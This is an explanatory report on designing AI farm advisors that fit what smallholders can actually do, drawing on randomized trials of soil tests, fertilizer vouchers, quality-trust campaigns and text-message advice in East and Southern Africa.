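# Designing AI advisors that account for what users can act on

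## The steps between advice and action

An AI advisor is a system, usually built on a large language model, that recommends actions a person may or may not carry out. People now ask these systems about crops, illnesses, small businesses and household money. Many of these people have little cash, little time and one shop within walking distance, so correct advice can still be useless to them. Economists have studied this gap between correct and useful advice for decades, mostly in agricultural extension, which brings farming knowledge and advice to farmers, traditionally through visiting agents.

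*An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026), an essay in In Development Magazine, gives the example of a farmer in Kenya who has had a bad year. The weather has favoured fall armyworm, a pest whose larvae ruin crops across Africa. She opens an app, speaks to it in Kikuyu and photographs her maize leaves. The app confirms armyworm and recommends a chemical spray. The spray costs more than she can pay, so she now knows what is wrong with her field but can do no more about it than before.

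Pethe's farmer is fictional, but the first half of her story already happens. According to iAfrica, John Wambua, a farmer in Kenya's Machakos County, photographs his maize and gets an armyworm diagnosis within 20 seconds. *Using AI to Fight World Hunger* (Swanson, Curtis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accurate advice, which is likely to be correct, from relevant advice, which fits the farmer's language, logistics and economic situation. In the second half of Pethe's story, the spray recommendation is accurate but not relevant.

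### Where advice gets lost

The idea of a chain from advice to outcome is old. The Yale economist Robert Evenson, reviewing 57 studies of agricultural extension, described the steps as awareness, knowledge, adoption and productivity, and stressed that each takes skill and effort from both the extension agent and the farmer. For an AI advisor, it helps to divide the sequence further into reach, understanding, belief, means, action and result, because the team that builds a chatbot can fix problems at some of these steps but has no control over others.

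Registration counts don't show how many farmers use digital services or benefit from them. *The promise of digital farmer services* (Keenan, Bulte and colleagues) reports that 56% of Kenyan farmers in a national phone survey had used some digital farming service, but only about a quarter of those users, or 15% of all the farmers, felt that it had done them any good. Kenya is well ahead of its neighbours. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 5% active users for sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, and lists literacy, language, cost, relevance and lack of awareness among the obstacles.

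A farmer who gets through may still not understand the answer, or the system may misinterpret her question. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, describes speech and translation problems in five pilot AI advisors the group ran in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. One system mistook a Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" for the word for mosquitoes and answered accordingly. Translation software sometimes turned "paddy" into "money". The teams struggled to support some languages at all, including Kikuyu, which Pethe's farmer speaks. In a survey of more than 800 users of the pilots, 33% said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling said so more often. Nearly a third of the sample had a university, polytechnic or similar qualification, so the figure is probably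 higher for ordinary smallholders (farmers working small plots, often partly for the family's own food).

People may understand advice and still not believe it. *Realizing the potential of digital development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) reports that 70% of farmers in India distrust extension workers' recommendations. Phone spam is common in many poorer countries, so people ignore messages from numbers they don't know. Farmers also have good reason to be suspicious, since much of the farming advice on offer comes from dealers who sell the products they recommend.

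The next step is having the means to act, which the armyworm farmer lacked. Half of the pilot users who had not applied the advice blamed unavailable inputs or lack of money. That is the best direct evidence that her problem is common among users of AI advice, but it covers only people who already used the services and did not act, and it relies on the reasons they gave. Some may have doubted the app but found it easier to tell an interviewer that they were short of cash.

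A farmer who has the money and the product and fully trusts the advice may still not act. She may forget, or be away during the week for spraying. She may also have good reasons to decline. Davis, Gandhi and colleagues point out in *Agricultural Extension Services* that farmers do not necessarily aim for the highest yield. They weigh yield against cost, and a cautious farmer may refuse a practice that pays on average but could ruin her in a dry year. Extension services have tended to recommend whatever raised yields on test plots, and Davis and colleagues think this has reduced both trust in the services and adoption of their advice.

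Finally, the action has to produce a result. It may not if the rain fails, prices fall, or the recommendation was wrong for that soil. Davis and colleagues note that only 12 of 41 rigorously evaluated programmes significantly improved yields or profits.

Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service reaches half the farmers in a district, that 70% of those understand the advice, 60% of those believe it, half of those can afford it, and 80% of those who can afford it go ahead. Then

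0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.084,

so about 8 farmers in 100 act. Perfect comprehension would raise that to 12, and removing the money problem would raise it to about 17. The real gain from better comprehension would probably be smaller than the sum implies, because the shares depend on one another. The people whom a better speech system newly serves are likely to have less schooling and less money than the earlier users, so more of them will drop out at the next link.

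### What the farmer can do, and what counts as following advice

A user's feasible set is the actions they could carry out with the money, labour, time, inputs and rights they have when the decision falls due. For the armyworm farmer, it excludes spraying the whole field but might include picking larvae off by hand, treating the worst rows or leaving the crop alone. The set depends on the date, since the farmer might be able to afford the same spray a month after harvest but not a month before. Rights can also limit it. A tenant, for example, may have the cash to plant trees but lack permission.

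A binding constraint is a limit whose removal, by itself, would change what the user does. If a small loan would have the farmer spraying tomorrow, cash is her binding constraint. But if the local dealer has also run out of the product, neither a loan nor a delivery to the shop would be enough on its own. Neither shortage is then binding under the definition, although together they stop her from spraying. Designers easily misread people in this position, because each remedy seems to fail when tried alone.

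Take-up means using the advisory service at all. Adoption means carrying out the recommended practice, whether or not the advice was the cause, so a farmer who had been spreading lime on her soil for ten years before a chatbot suggested it counts as an adopter. Compliance, which operations researchers call adherence, is the share of the advice received that the user carries out. A service can score high on compliance by recommending what people would have done anyway. To detect this, an evaluator needs to know the baseline action, which is what the user would do without the advice.

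### How a randomized trial finds the baseline

Researchers can't observe the same farmer in the same season both with and without advice, so they offer the service to some farmers at random, withhold it from the rest (the control group), and compare the two groups later. Because the groups differ only by chance, large groups will be similar in wealth, skill and soil, and the control group's behaviour can serve as the baseline for the farmers who were offered the service. A treatment arm is a group that receives one version of the service. A trial might have one arm with text messages, another with messages plus a fertilizer discount, and a control group with neither.

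Comparing users with non-users is cheaper but misleading. Evenson observes that better farmers seek out advice and agents seek out better farmers, so the users would have done well without the advice. Careful matching does not always remove this bias. Davis and colleagues describe a service in India and Kenya that sent farmers personal advice based on photographs of their crops. Its users appeared to have benefited when compared with similar-looking non-users, but in a comparison with a randomized control group, personal advice did no more for knowledge or practice than generic advice did.

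Trials often assign whole villages to the same group because farmers share advice. In the studies Evenson reviewed, most farmers named other farmers as their main source of information, and users of the AI pilots told interviewers that they passed answers on to their peers. If a farmer with the service passes advice to a neighbour in the control group, both improve and the measured effect shrinks towards zero. Assigning whole villages requires more participants, because neighbours share weather and dealers, so fifty farmers in one village provide less information than fifty scattered ones.

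Suppose 1,000 farmers are offered a chatbot and 1,000 are not. 30% of the first group use it, and nobody in the second does. A season later, 23% of the first group have adopted the practice, against 20% of the second. The effect of the offer, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average difference between everyone offered the chatbot, including those who ignored it, and everyone not offered it, which is 3 percentage points. The effect on those who used the chatbot because of the offer is that difference divided by the difference in use, or 3 / 0.3 = 10 points. This calculation is valid only if the offer has no effect on people who ignore it. A ministry deciding whether to pay for the chatbot for a whole district should use the 3-point effect, while a developer who wants to know whether the advice works for those who listen to it should use the 10-point effect.

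### From visiting agents to chatbots

Formal agricultural extension began in the 1850s to carry findings from research centres to farms. In the United States, a 1914 law set up a national service that ties county agents to universities. Pethe notes that American farmers can also draw on many other resources, such as federal crop insurance and a credit system designed for them, so advice there often reaches people who have some means of following it. In poorer countries, the World Bank promoted "training and visit" from the 1970s, in which staff followed a rigid timetable of regular training and visits to farmers. By the mid-1990s critics wanted less lecturing, and interest moved to farmer field schools, where farmers learn by experiment and from each other.

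There are too few extension agents to advise all farmers. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach report that governments in low- and middle-income countries employ about 400,000 agents, and that in many countries each agent would have to serve more than 1,000 farmers. In India, only 6% of farmers said they had received any advice from an agent in the past year. Estimates for Kenya range from 1,000 to 5,000 farmers per agent, compared with a recommended 400. Access is also unequal. Pethe cites a finding that large farmers in India are 22 times more likely to see a government officer than farmers with less than a hectare.

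Digital extension, which delivers advice by text message, voice call, video, app or chatbot, developed as a cheaper way to reach farmers. The nonprofit Digital Green filmed farmers demonstrating a practice and showed the films in other villages. With this method, the cost of getting one farmer to change one practice fell from about $35 to about $3.50. Text messages and recorded calls are cheaper still, since one more recipient costs almost nothing. In the Indian state of Odisha, an NGO helped design a digital service that the government then took over, and by 2023 it reached more than 6 million farmers, according to the Innovation Commission's *Digital Agriculture* (2023).

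Chatbots let the farmer choose the question. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe et al., 2024) describes an early one from Digital Green, which searches a library of vetted documents and has a language model write the reply. At the time, it had served some 15,000 farmers in four countries and answered over 75% of queries successfully. That is a good rate for the first steps between advice and action, and the armyworm farmer's query would have counted as a success. State governments have since built their own chatbots. Maharashtra's MahaVISTAAR passed 3 million downloads within a few months, and *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (World Bank, 2026) describes a planned feature that would help farmers fill in forms for direct benefit payments. Unlike a diagnosis, a completed form can get a farmer money.

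### Why the evidence comes from farms

Most of the rigorous evidence on advice to people with few resources is about farmers. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials on poverty, reviewed 41 randomized evaluations of farm advice. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion piece by researchers who evaluated a digital advice service, reports more than 15 trials of digital advice in eight countries.

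Part of the reason is scale, since about 2 billion people live in smallholder households and governments were already paying to advise them. Farming also suits randomized trials, because a phone service can send messages to a random half of a list at trivial cost. That is how *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) could pool six text-message experiments covering 128,000 farmers. The advice also often leads to a recorded purchase, which gives researchers a check on what farmers report. In four Kenyan trials, effects looked larger in farmers' own reports than in sales and coupon records, presumably because farmers who had just received ten messages about lime were inclined to say they had used it.

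Nearly all of this work tested fixed messages, videos or human agents. Trials of AI advice are newer. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*, for example, tests a WhatsApp chatbot for Kenyan farmers and the village agents who serve them. The older trials are still quite informative about belief, means and action, because better-written advice doesn't lower the price of a spray. They are less informative about reach and understanding, where a system that takes questions and replies in the farmer's language could do much better than a text message.

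### What a designer has to settle

The questions below depend on each other roughly in this order. A team that skips one tends to discover it later, at greater expense.

1. Is information what the user lacks? If the farmer already knew about the spray, a faster diagnosis gains her nothing.
2. How much could advice alone change what people do? The answer caps what the service can be worth, however good the model.
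3. What constraints does this user face, and does the model use them once it has them?
4. Which of the actions left in the feasible set should it recommend?
5. When should the advice arrive, how should it express doubt, and why would anyone trust it?
6. Does it need to come with credit, inputs or a buyer?
7. Who could end up worse off for following it?
8. How will anyone know whether it worked?

The last question needs an answer before launch, because once every farmer in a district has the app, none are left to form a control group. Davis and colleagues add that a randomized rollout agreed at the start can be fairly cheap, because most of a trial's cost usually comes from running and monitoring the service, which the implementer has to do anyway.

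## Finding out whether information is what the user lacks

Information helps a person only if it could change what they do. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is how much better someone would do by learning a fact before choosing than by choosing without it.

Let F be the user's feasible set, θ the fact she does not know, and u(a, θ) her payoff from action a when the fact is θ. If she must choose without knowing θ, she does best to take the action with the highest average payoff. If she learns θ in time, she can take the best action for each case. The value of information is the gap between the two:

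V = E[ max u(a, θ) ] − max E[ u(a, θ) ],

where both maximums run over the actions a in F, and E averages over the possible values of θ, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

V is never negative, since a user who learns θ can always ignore it. If F contains only one action, both terms equal that action's average payoff, so V is zero. V is also zero if she already knows θ, or if the same action is best whatever θ is.

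Suppose a farmer thinks there is an even chance that her soil is acidic. If she does nothing, she earns 100. Lime, which neutralizes acid soil, costs 30. After paying for it she earns 150 on acidic soil and 70 on any other soil, where lime does nothing. With 30 in cash she can afford it, and without a soil test she should buy it:

0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 70 = 110, against 100 for doing nothing.

With a test, she limes only if the soil is acidic:

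0.5 × 150 + 0.5 × 100 = 125.

So the test is worth 15 to her. Her neighbour has an identical field but only 10 in cash, so he can't afford to lime. He earns 100 on average with or without the test, so it is worth nothing to him.

The farmer's 15 comes entirely from cases where the test stops her from buying lime she doesn't need. A team that judged its soil-testing service by lime adoption would see adoption among farmers like her fall from 100% to 50%, and might close a service that was working.

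With a loan of 20 but no test, the neighbour limes, and his average income rises by 10. With both the loan and the test, it rises by 25. A trial of the test alone would have shown no benefit for him, and a trial of the loan alone would have shown less than half the benefit of the two together.

The test is worth nothing to the neighbour if he must lime either the whole field or none of it. If he could lime a third of the field for 10, with a third of the gain, the test would be worth 5 to him. The test is worth 15 to the farmer if it is always right. If it is right 80% of the time, it is worth 7 to her, and below 62.5% it is worth nothing, because she would do better to lime whatever the result.

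### A trial that crossed advice with money

In 2014, fewer than 1% of maize farmers in a sample of 1,050 households in Tanzania's Morogoro Rural District used fertilizer. Harou, Madajewicz and colleagues (2022), in *The joint effects of information and financing constraints on technology adoption*, tested the explanation that farmers were reluctant to invest without evidence that fertilizer would pay on their own land, and that evidence alone would not be enough because they could not finance the purchase.

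Agronomists tested soil from each household's main maize plot. The team randomly assigned 782 farmers in 20 villages to four groups. One group received a card showing what their soil lacked and how much of which fertilizers to apply. Another received a voucher worth 80,000 shillings, about $40, which covered most recommendations for half an acre. A third received both, and the control group received neither. The other 268 households lived in 27 villages where nobody received anything, and the team left them out of its main comparisons because they differed from the rest at the start. The cards and vouchers arrived in January 2016, just before planting.

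*Relaxing Credit and Information Constraints* (Tamim, Harou and colleagues, 2022) reports results for each group, including those from a later visit in 2019. Each figure below is the difference from the control group on the tested plot.

| Group | Farmers using fertilizer, 2016 | Fertilizer, 2016 (kg/acre) | Reported maize yield, 2016 (kg/acre) | Fertilizer, 2019 (kg/acre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
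| Advice only | +4 points | −0.2 | −23 | −1.3 |
| Voucher only | +30 points | +8.7 | +50 | +0.4 |
| Advice and voucher | +71 points | +27.2 | +101 | −1.5 |

Advice alone had almost no effect. The voucher alone got nearly a third of farmers to use fertilizer, but their yield gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Only farmers who received both had a clear yield gain, of roughly a quarter. That gain came in a drought year, when yields in the other groups fell by about 30%.

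Money alone achieved so little because farmers mostly bought the wrong fertilizer. According to UC Davis' *Increasing Maize Yields with Soil Testing and Subsidies in Tanzania*, a brief by the trial team, the voucher-only farmers who bought fertilizer mostly chose urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, as the government advised. That advice was more than 20 years old and left out sulfur, the nutrient these soils most often lacked. Based on the soil tests, 95% of farmers received a recommendation for ammonium sulfate, which supplies sulfur.

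At least 37 farmers in 100 (71 − 30 − 4) would use fertilizer if they had both the information on the card and the money from the voucher, but not if they had only one.

The team's profit figures for the combined group differ. Harou and colleagues put the net gain, after the full cost of inputs and soil tests, at about seven days' wages. University of Illinois' *Tanzania field trial finds soil testing and subsidies can increase fertilizer use* gives it as 37,000 shillings, or $16, on a one-acre farm. The UC Davis brief gives 103,000 shillings, or 21 days' wages. The smaller figure matches the published paper and is safer to use. The other two groups had no clear yield gain to offset the cost of fertilizer.

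### What happened when the vouchers stopped

After the 2016 harvest survey, the researchers gave soil-based recommendations to the farmers who had not yet received them, and the vouchers ended. In August 2019 they found 920 of the 1,050 households again. Fertilizer use was the same in all groups and had fallen back close to its starting level. Only 1.4% of farmers put any on the tested plot, compared with 0.8% in 2014.

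Tamim, Harou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Relaxing Credit and Information Constraints*, the journal version of the follow-up, that credit constraints strongly limit investment in fertilizer. They reason that farmers had by then received the information and had found fertilizer profitable. If lack of information had been the main obstacle in 2014, providing it should have had some effect that outlasted the vouchers.

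This is reasonable, but the evidence that farmers still knew what to apply is thin. Harou and Tamim (2024), in *Technology adoption and farmer beliefs*, scored how well farmers could recall the recommended products. In 2016 the advice-only group scored 2.9 standard deviations above the control group, and the group with both scored 4.3 above. By 2019 the first gap had vanished and the second had shrunk to about 0.4. Harou and Tamim interpret this as forgetting, but the gaps would have narrowed anyway because the control farmers had since received their own recommendations. Control farmers had also never seen fertilizer be profitable on their own land. Only 416 households grew maize on the tested plot in 2019, down from 822 in 2016, and the follow-up doesn't count fertilizer that farmers put on their new plots.

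It is also uncertain whether yields rose at all. Tamim and colleagues estimated yields from how green each plot looked in satellite images. On the 491 plots with both measures, the combined group's yields in 2016 were 0.44 standard deviations above the control group's by farmers' reports, but 0.05 above by the satellite estimates, a difference indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers divided reported harvests by plot areas measured with GPS instead of the areas farmers gave, the gain of 101 kg per acre fell to 41 kg and was no longer significant.

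The researchers reply that satellites are unreliable on small plots and on plots where maize is grown with other crops. On maize-only plots larger than 1.75 acres, the satellite data do show a gain of 0.25 standard deviations. They add that they mapped the 2016 plots in 2019, relying on farmers' memory of the boundaries. This explains how the satellites could have missed a real gain, but it doesn't establish that there was one. A result that appears only when the sample is limited to large, maize-only plots is weak support. The registry entry, Harou (2020), *Farmer soils information for decision making*, was made after the last survey, so it isn't evidence of which comparisons the team had planned.

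The reported gain works out at 3.7 kg of maize per kilogram of fertilizer, which is at least believable. Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations*, cite 2 to 3 kg from reviews of Malawi's fertilizer subsidy and found about 5 kg in their own trial there, also based on farmers' reports. The increase in fertilizer use, which matters more for diagnosis, does not depend on the satellites.

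### Returns, risk and cash

Farmers may also have stopped because fertilizer didn't pay well enough, rather than because they lacked cash. If 80,000 shillings covered half an acre, fertilizer for a full acre cost about 160,000, so a profit of 37,000 is a return of about 23% in a season. With the UC Davis figure it would be 64%. A poor household might well turn down 23%. That return is also an average, and Tamim and colleagues found that the most productive farmers accounted for most of the gain. The combined group's reported yields rose by 0.71 standard deviations on the more fertile soils and by a statistically insignificant 0.20 on the poorer soils. Farmers with poor soil may have tried fertilizer, seen little benefit and sensibly stopped.

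Risk is another possible explanation. A farmer pays for fertilizer before she knows whether the rains will come, and in 2016 they mostly didn't. But fertilizer users did better than their neighbours during that drought, so they may have learned that fertilizer offers some protection. The drought could also have left them without savings for the next year, in which case the explanation would again be a lack of cash.

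If cash is the obstacle, farmers may be too poor to buy fertilizer at any time of year, or they may have the money after harvest but spend it before planting. The trial team suspects that timing matters, and suggests in its brief that a smaller subsidy could be enough if farmers got it right after harvest.

The trial can't separate these explanations because a voucher acts on all of them. It makes fertilizer more profitable by lowering the price, lets the farmer avoid risking her own money, and gives her purchasing power in January, when she has the least. Tamim and colleagues therefore list credit constraints, uninsured risk and farmers' own preferences as possible causes in their 2022 version.

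### Where doubt was the obstacle

In a separate trial in the same part of Tanzania, a team that included two of the soil-test researchers found that information about the fertilizer, rather than the soil, could change what farmers bought even without a subsidy. Urea should contain 46% nitrogen, but nobody can check this by looking at it, and many farmers suspect dealers of tampering with it. An earlier study tested urea from every dealer in the region in laboratories and found that less than 1% of samples contained too little nitrogen.

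Michelson, Magomba and Maertens (2024), in *Restoring Trust*, shared this in a randomly chosen half of the region's 100 markets. They put up posters, left pamphlets in the shops, and held meetings in 74 nearby villages to explain the test results. They worked visibly with Sokoine University of Agriculture, which farmers in the region trust. To measure beliefs, interviewers asked farmers to imagine ten people like themselves each buying a one-kilogram bag at a given market that week, and to say how many bags would be bad.

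At the start, 77% of farmers had some doubt, and on average they expected two bad bags in ten. The campaign cut the expected number by 0.6 and raised the share of farmers buying urea by 10 percentage points, from a base of 37%. Most of the new buyers had never used fertilizer before. The researchers found no effect on maize yields, but they measured yields in only 29 villages, too few to detect a modest gain. They also lost a third of the farmers between the two surveys, at similar rates in both groups.

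So doubt about quality kept about one farmer in ten from buying. The true share may be higher, since more than half of the farmers in the informed villages still had doubts afterwards. But many farmers had other reasons not to buy. Of those who had no concerns at the outset, 60% had not bought urea the season before. Farmers in this trial were also much closer to buying than those in the soil-test trial, almost none of whom used fertilizer on their maize, and information can change a decision more easily when the person can already pay.

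A chatbot that explained when and how to apply urea would not have addressed this obstacle, because a lack of instructions wasn't what held farmers back. They might never have mentioned their suspicion of the dealer unless someone asked.

### A voucher that worked and advice that didn't

The trial by Assefa and colleagues in Malawi, which covered 2,034 households in 113 villages in the 2024/25 season, resembles the Tanzanian one. Some villages received soil reports with recommended products, others received the reports plus a voucher for about $100 of any fertilizer at a nearby shop, and the control villages got their reports only after the trial's harvest. The reports alone had no effect. Farmers who received both applied about 30 kg more fertilizer to the tested plot, and those who grew maize there harvested 19% more.

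The receipts, unlike the totals, show that farmers spent the vouchers on equal amounts of urea and a standard blended fertilizer, the same mix as the national subsidy package. They did this whether or not their soil report had recommended urea. The reports recommended potassium products to about 900 farmers, but hardly any applied them. None of the 143 farmers advised to use lime applied any.

So the money seems to explain the whole effect, though the researchers can't confirm this directly because the trial had no voucher-only group. They also can't tell why farmers ignored the advice. They have no data on what the shops stocked, and only 14% of farmers who used the voucher said it was enough for everything recommended. Two decades of subsidized urea may also have shaped what farmers think of as fertilizer. Assefa and colleagues also cite Schut and Giller's suggestion that the recommendations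 may contain little usable information, like the unreliable test in the lime example, because soil varies so much within a field and tests have so much error.

Advice alone works in some places. Assefa and colleagues point to a trial in Ethiopia where soil-based recommendations raised fertilizer use and yields without a subsidy. They suggest the advice worked there because farmers already knew the recommended products and could buy them nearby. RiceAdvice, a phone app for rice farmers, also raised profits through advice alone.

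### A procedure for diagnosis

The value-of-information formula suggests that the most useful question to ask a prospective user is what she would do given each possible answer. For example, an interviewer could ask, "Suppose the test finds that your soil is acidic. What would you do before planting? And if it finds that it isn't?" If she gives the same reply to both, the test has no value to her as things stand, and the next question is what she would need for her replies to differ. An AI advisor can ask this in conversation before it gives advice. Interviewers should also ask about doubts, using concrete numbers like the ten bags, since people may not volunteer that they think the dealer is a cheat.

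Answers about past behaviour are less reliable. In Malawi, 61% of the farmers who had only the soil report said they had followed it, yet they used no more fertilizer than the control group. About 57% applied at least one recommended product, mostly the common blend they would probably have bought anyway. Fewer than 4% applied exactly the recommended set.

The team should then check what users can buy by visiting shops in the weeks when users have to decide and recording which of the recommended products are in stock, in what sizes and at what price. A day or two of this in each district would have settled much of what remains unclear in Malawi. Cheryl Palm, a leader of the soil-test trial in Tanzania, said that many rural areas there did not have the correct fertilizers at all. If users doubt a product, the team can buy samples and test them to see whether the doubt is justified.

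Designers can also look at people who already know what the advisor would tell them and have no more money than the rest. If these people don't act on it either, information is unlikely to be the main obstacle, as with the Tanzanian farmers who trusted the urea and still didn't buy it. This is only a hint, because well-informed people differ in other ways too.

Sometimes these steps settle the matter. If no shop within reach sells the product, the team doesn't need a trial to learn that advice to buy it will fail. A trial is worth running when the interviews and shop visits suggest different answers and the result would change what the team builds. The formula applies to the team as well. If a ministry will fund only a chatbot whatever the trial finds, the trial is worth nothing to the ministry.

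The trial should have four groups, who receive advice, means, both or neither, and it should make its offers just before people have to decide. Purchases are a better outcome than yields for a small trial. Assefa and colleagues calculated that their 113 villages gave them an 85 to 90% chance of detecting a 13% yield gain over the control group, but about a 50% chance of detecting the same difference between their two treated groups. If the team can assign people individually, about 75 per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 20% in the share of people who buy. The trial needs more people if it assigns whole villages, or if it aims to show that advice and means together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. The team should record which products people buy as well as how much they spend.

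| What raises purchases | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone, as much as both together | Users lacked information | Whether they buy again next season |
| Means alone, as much as both together | Users lacked means, and the advice adds nothing | Whether they bought what the advice named |
| Only both together | Users lacked both | Whether purchases last when the means stop |
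| Each alone, and both together more | Some users lacked one, some the other | Which users responded to which offer |
| Nothing | Something else stops them, or the action isn't worth it | Stock, labour, land rights, returns |

If means matter, a second round can find out which kind by testing separately the things a voucher combines. A loan to buy the product at full price, due after harvest, provides cash at planting and leaves the return almost unchanged. A rebate after harvest raises the return but provides no cash at planting. Free drought insurance reduces the risk and does little else. If the loan raises purchases, cash at planting was the problem. If only the rebate does, the product costs too much for what it yields, and if only the insurance does, farmers were afraid of a bad year. A farmer who refuses the loan may still be short of cash but afraid of owing money if the crop fails,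 so it's worth trying the loan and the insurance together before ruling cash out. Offering the product at the same price just after harvest tests whether farmers have the money then but no longer have it by planting.

The team should also check directly whether returns are low, because an offer can persuade people to buy something that does them no good. The team can give the recommended inputs free to a few dozen randomly chosen farmers, weigh the harvests on their plots and on a matching set without the inputs, and work out the profit at the price farmers would pay. If the inputs aren't profitable on poor soils, farmers there were right not to buy them, and the advisor should stop recommending them for those soils.

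## How much behaviour advice alone changes

Many teams will be able to afford only advice, without credit or inputs, and they need a realistic idea of how many users will change what they do. The best estimate comes from six text-message experiments with 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda, which Fabregas and colleagues evaluated between 2015 and 2019.

### Six experiments on lime and fertilizer

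KALRO, Kenya's public agricultural research agency, sent the text messages in one trial. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, and Precision Development, a nonprofit that supports phone advice services, jointly ran two. One Acre Fund, a social enterprise that trains farmers and sells them inputs on credit, ran the other three. All six programmes promoted lime for acid soil. Four also promoted fertilizers, mostly types that few local farmers used.

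The researchers judged the programmes mainly by what farmers bought. For One Acre Fund's trials, they used its order records. In the other trials, farmers in both the treatment and control groups received discount coupons to redeem at local shops, which let the researchers trace each redemption to one person. In one season the coupon offered a choice between 10 kg of lime and a bar of soap, so that farmers who wanted lime but lacked cash could still choose it.

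| Trial | Farmers | Texts about lime | Control group following the lime advice | Effect of the texts (points) | Odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KALRO, Kenya | 773 | 2 | 11% | −1.1 | 0.87 (0.53–1.42) |
| Innovations for Poverty Action and Precision Development, Kenya, 2016 | 1,897 | 7–9 | 24% | +1.7 | 1.15 (0.86–1.54) |
| The same two, Kenya, 2017 | 5,890 | 6 | 30% | +3.1 | 1.31 (1.10–1.56) |
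| One Acre Fund, Kenya, 2017 | 4,884 | 6 | 10% | +3.4 | 1.38 (1.14–1.67) |
| One Acre Fund, Kenya, 2018 | 32,572 | 1–5 | 32% | +2.4 | 1.15 (1.08–1.22) |
| One Acre Fund, Rwanda, 2018 | 82,873 | 1–4 | 4% | +0.6 | 1.17 (1.04–1.32) |

In the two joint trials, farmers in areas that didn't need lime counted as following the advice if they bought none, which is why 24% of one control group and 30% of the other counted as following it.

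Fabregas and colleagues combined the trials in a meta-analysis, a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more. The odds ratio was 1.19 for lime, 1.27 for fertilizer and 1.22 (95% range 1.16 to 1.29) for all recommended inputs and practices. The texts got about 2 more farmers in 100 to follow a recommendation. The lime and fertilizer figures are based on purchases, while the combined figure includes a few practices that only the surveys recorded.

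These farmers were better able than most to act on advice. About 93% were past clients of One Acre Fund, which supplies farm inputs on credit, and the rest had coupons for 15 to 50% off. The control groups had the same credit and coupons, so the comparison is fair, but farmers with neither would probably respond less.

### What an odds ratio of 1.22 means

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of farmers would buy lime without the texts, the odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. The texts multiply the odds by 1.22, to 0.136, which is a probability of 0.136 / 1.136 = 11.9%, a gain of about 2 percentage points. If 40% would buy it without the texts, the same calculation gives 44.9%, a gain of about 5 percentage points.

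Odds ratios are less intuitive than percentage points, but they vary less between these trials. One Acre Fund's texts added 0.6 percentage points in Rwanda and 2.4 in Kenya in 2018, with odds ratios of 1.17 and 1.15. The texts worked about equally well in both countries, but the percentage-point gain was four times as large in Kenya because far more farmers there were already close to buying.

The next table applies the ratio of 1.22 to other starting points. The last column assumes the service spends 3 cents per farmer.

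| Would act anyway | Act with texts | Gain (points) | Cost per extra adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.2 | $13.80 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.9 | $1.55 |
| 40% | 44.9% | 4.9 | $0.62 |
| 70% | 74.0% | 4.0 | $0.75 |
| 95% | 95.9% | 0.9 | $3.47 |

Control-group rates in the trials ranged from about 2% to 41%, so the other rows are extrapolations. The first row is still a useful warning. In the Tanzanian soil-test trial, almost nobody used fertilizer at the start. With a ratio of 1.22, advice alone would raise use there by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with the 71-point gain among farmers who received both advice and a voucher.

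### The cost of one more adopter

Some Kenyan services charged less than 0.3 cents per text in 2020. Ten texts at 0.3 cents cost 3 cents per farmer, and if they lead 2 farmers in 100 to change what they do, each extra adopter costs $0.03 / 0.02 = $1.50. Fabregas and colleagues also arrive at $1.50, based on three texts at 1 cent each.

For comparison, KALRO's field days, where farmers visit demonstration plots, cost an estimated $38 to $46 per extra lime user, even if only a fifth of the budget counts towards lime. One Acre Fund tried paying its field officers 50 cents for each farmer who bought lime. This cost $1.88 per extra buyer, slightly more than the texts, but raised the share of farmers buying by 13 percentage points. An organisation that already has staff in the villages may therefore get many more farmers to buy lime by paying staff for each buyer than by sending texts.

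The estimate that texts return $46 for each dollar spent depends on more assumptions. The cost is based on seven texts per farmer at a bulk price of a tenth of a cent each, or 0.7 cents in total. On average, the texts led farmers to buy an extra 1.18 kg of lime and 0.43 kg of fertilizer. Fabregas and colleagues estimated the profit per farmer at 25 cents from the lime and 7 cents from the fertilizer, using yield gains from separate field experiments and subtracting the cost of buying, carrying and applying the inputs. The combined profit of 32 cents is about 46 times the cost of the texts.

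The organisations paid about 1 cent per text, which cuts the ratio to less than 5:1. The online appendix by Fabregas and colleagues adds about $1,500 in fixed costs for staff and for testing messages. With those costs included, the ratio is between 4:1 and 14:1, depending on the price of a text. That range is a better guide for anyone other than a government or a phone company.

The profit estimate for fertilizer is shaky because the extra 0.43 kg is not statistically distinguishable from zero and the calculation assumes that each kilogram produces 2.48 kg of maize. If each kilogram produced only about 2 kg, the low end of the Malawian figures, there would be no profit. The estimate for lime is more reliable. Even if farmers bought only 0.1 kg more lime, the bottom of the 95% range, the profit would be about 2 cents per farmer, several times the bulk price of the texts. But nobody measured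 harvests in these six trials, so both estimates depend on farmers getting the same results as the experimental plots.

### Texts worked partly as reminders

The texts raised the share of farmers who knew that lime treats acid soil by 8 percentage points, four times the gain in purchases. But the gain in purchases may not have come from teaching, because it seems to have faded when the texts stopped, and farmers who had learned what lime does would still know it the next year. Among farmers who received texts for only one season, the odds ratios in the next season were 1.06 for lime and 1.08 for fertilizer, neither distinguishable from no effect. These estimates are imprecise, so some of the effect may have survived. When the organisations sent texts for a second season, the effect on lime persisted, with an odds ratio of 1.29.

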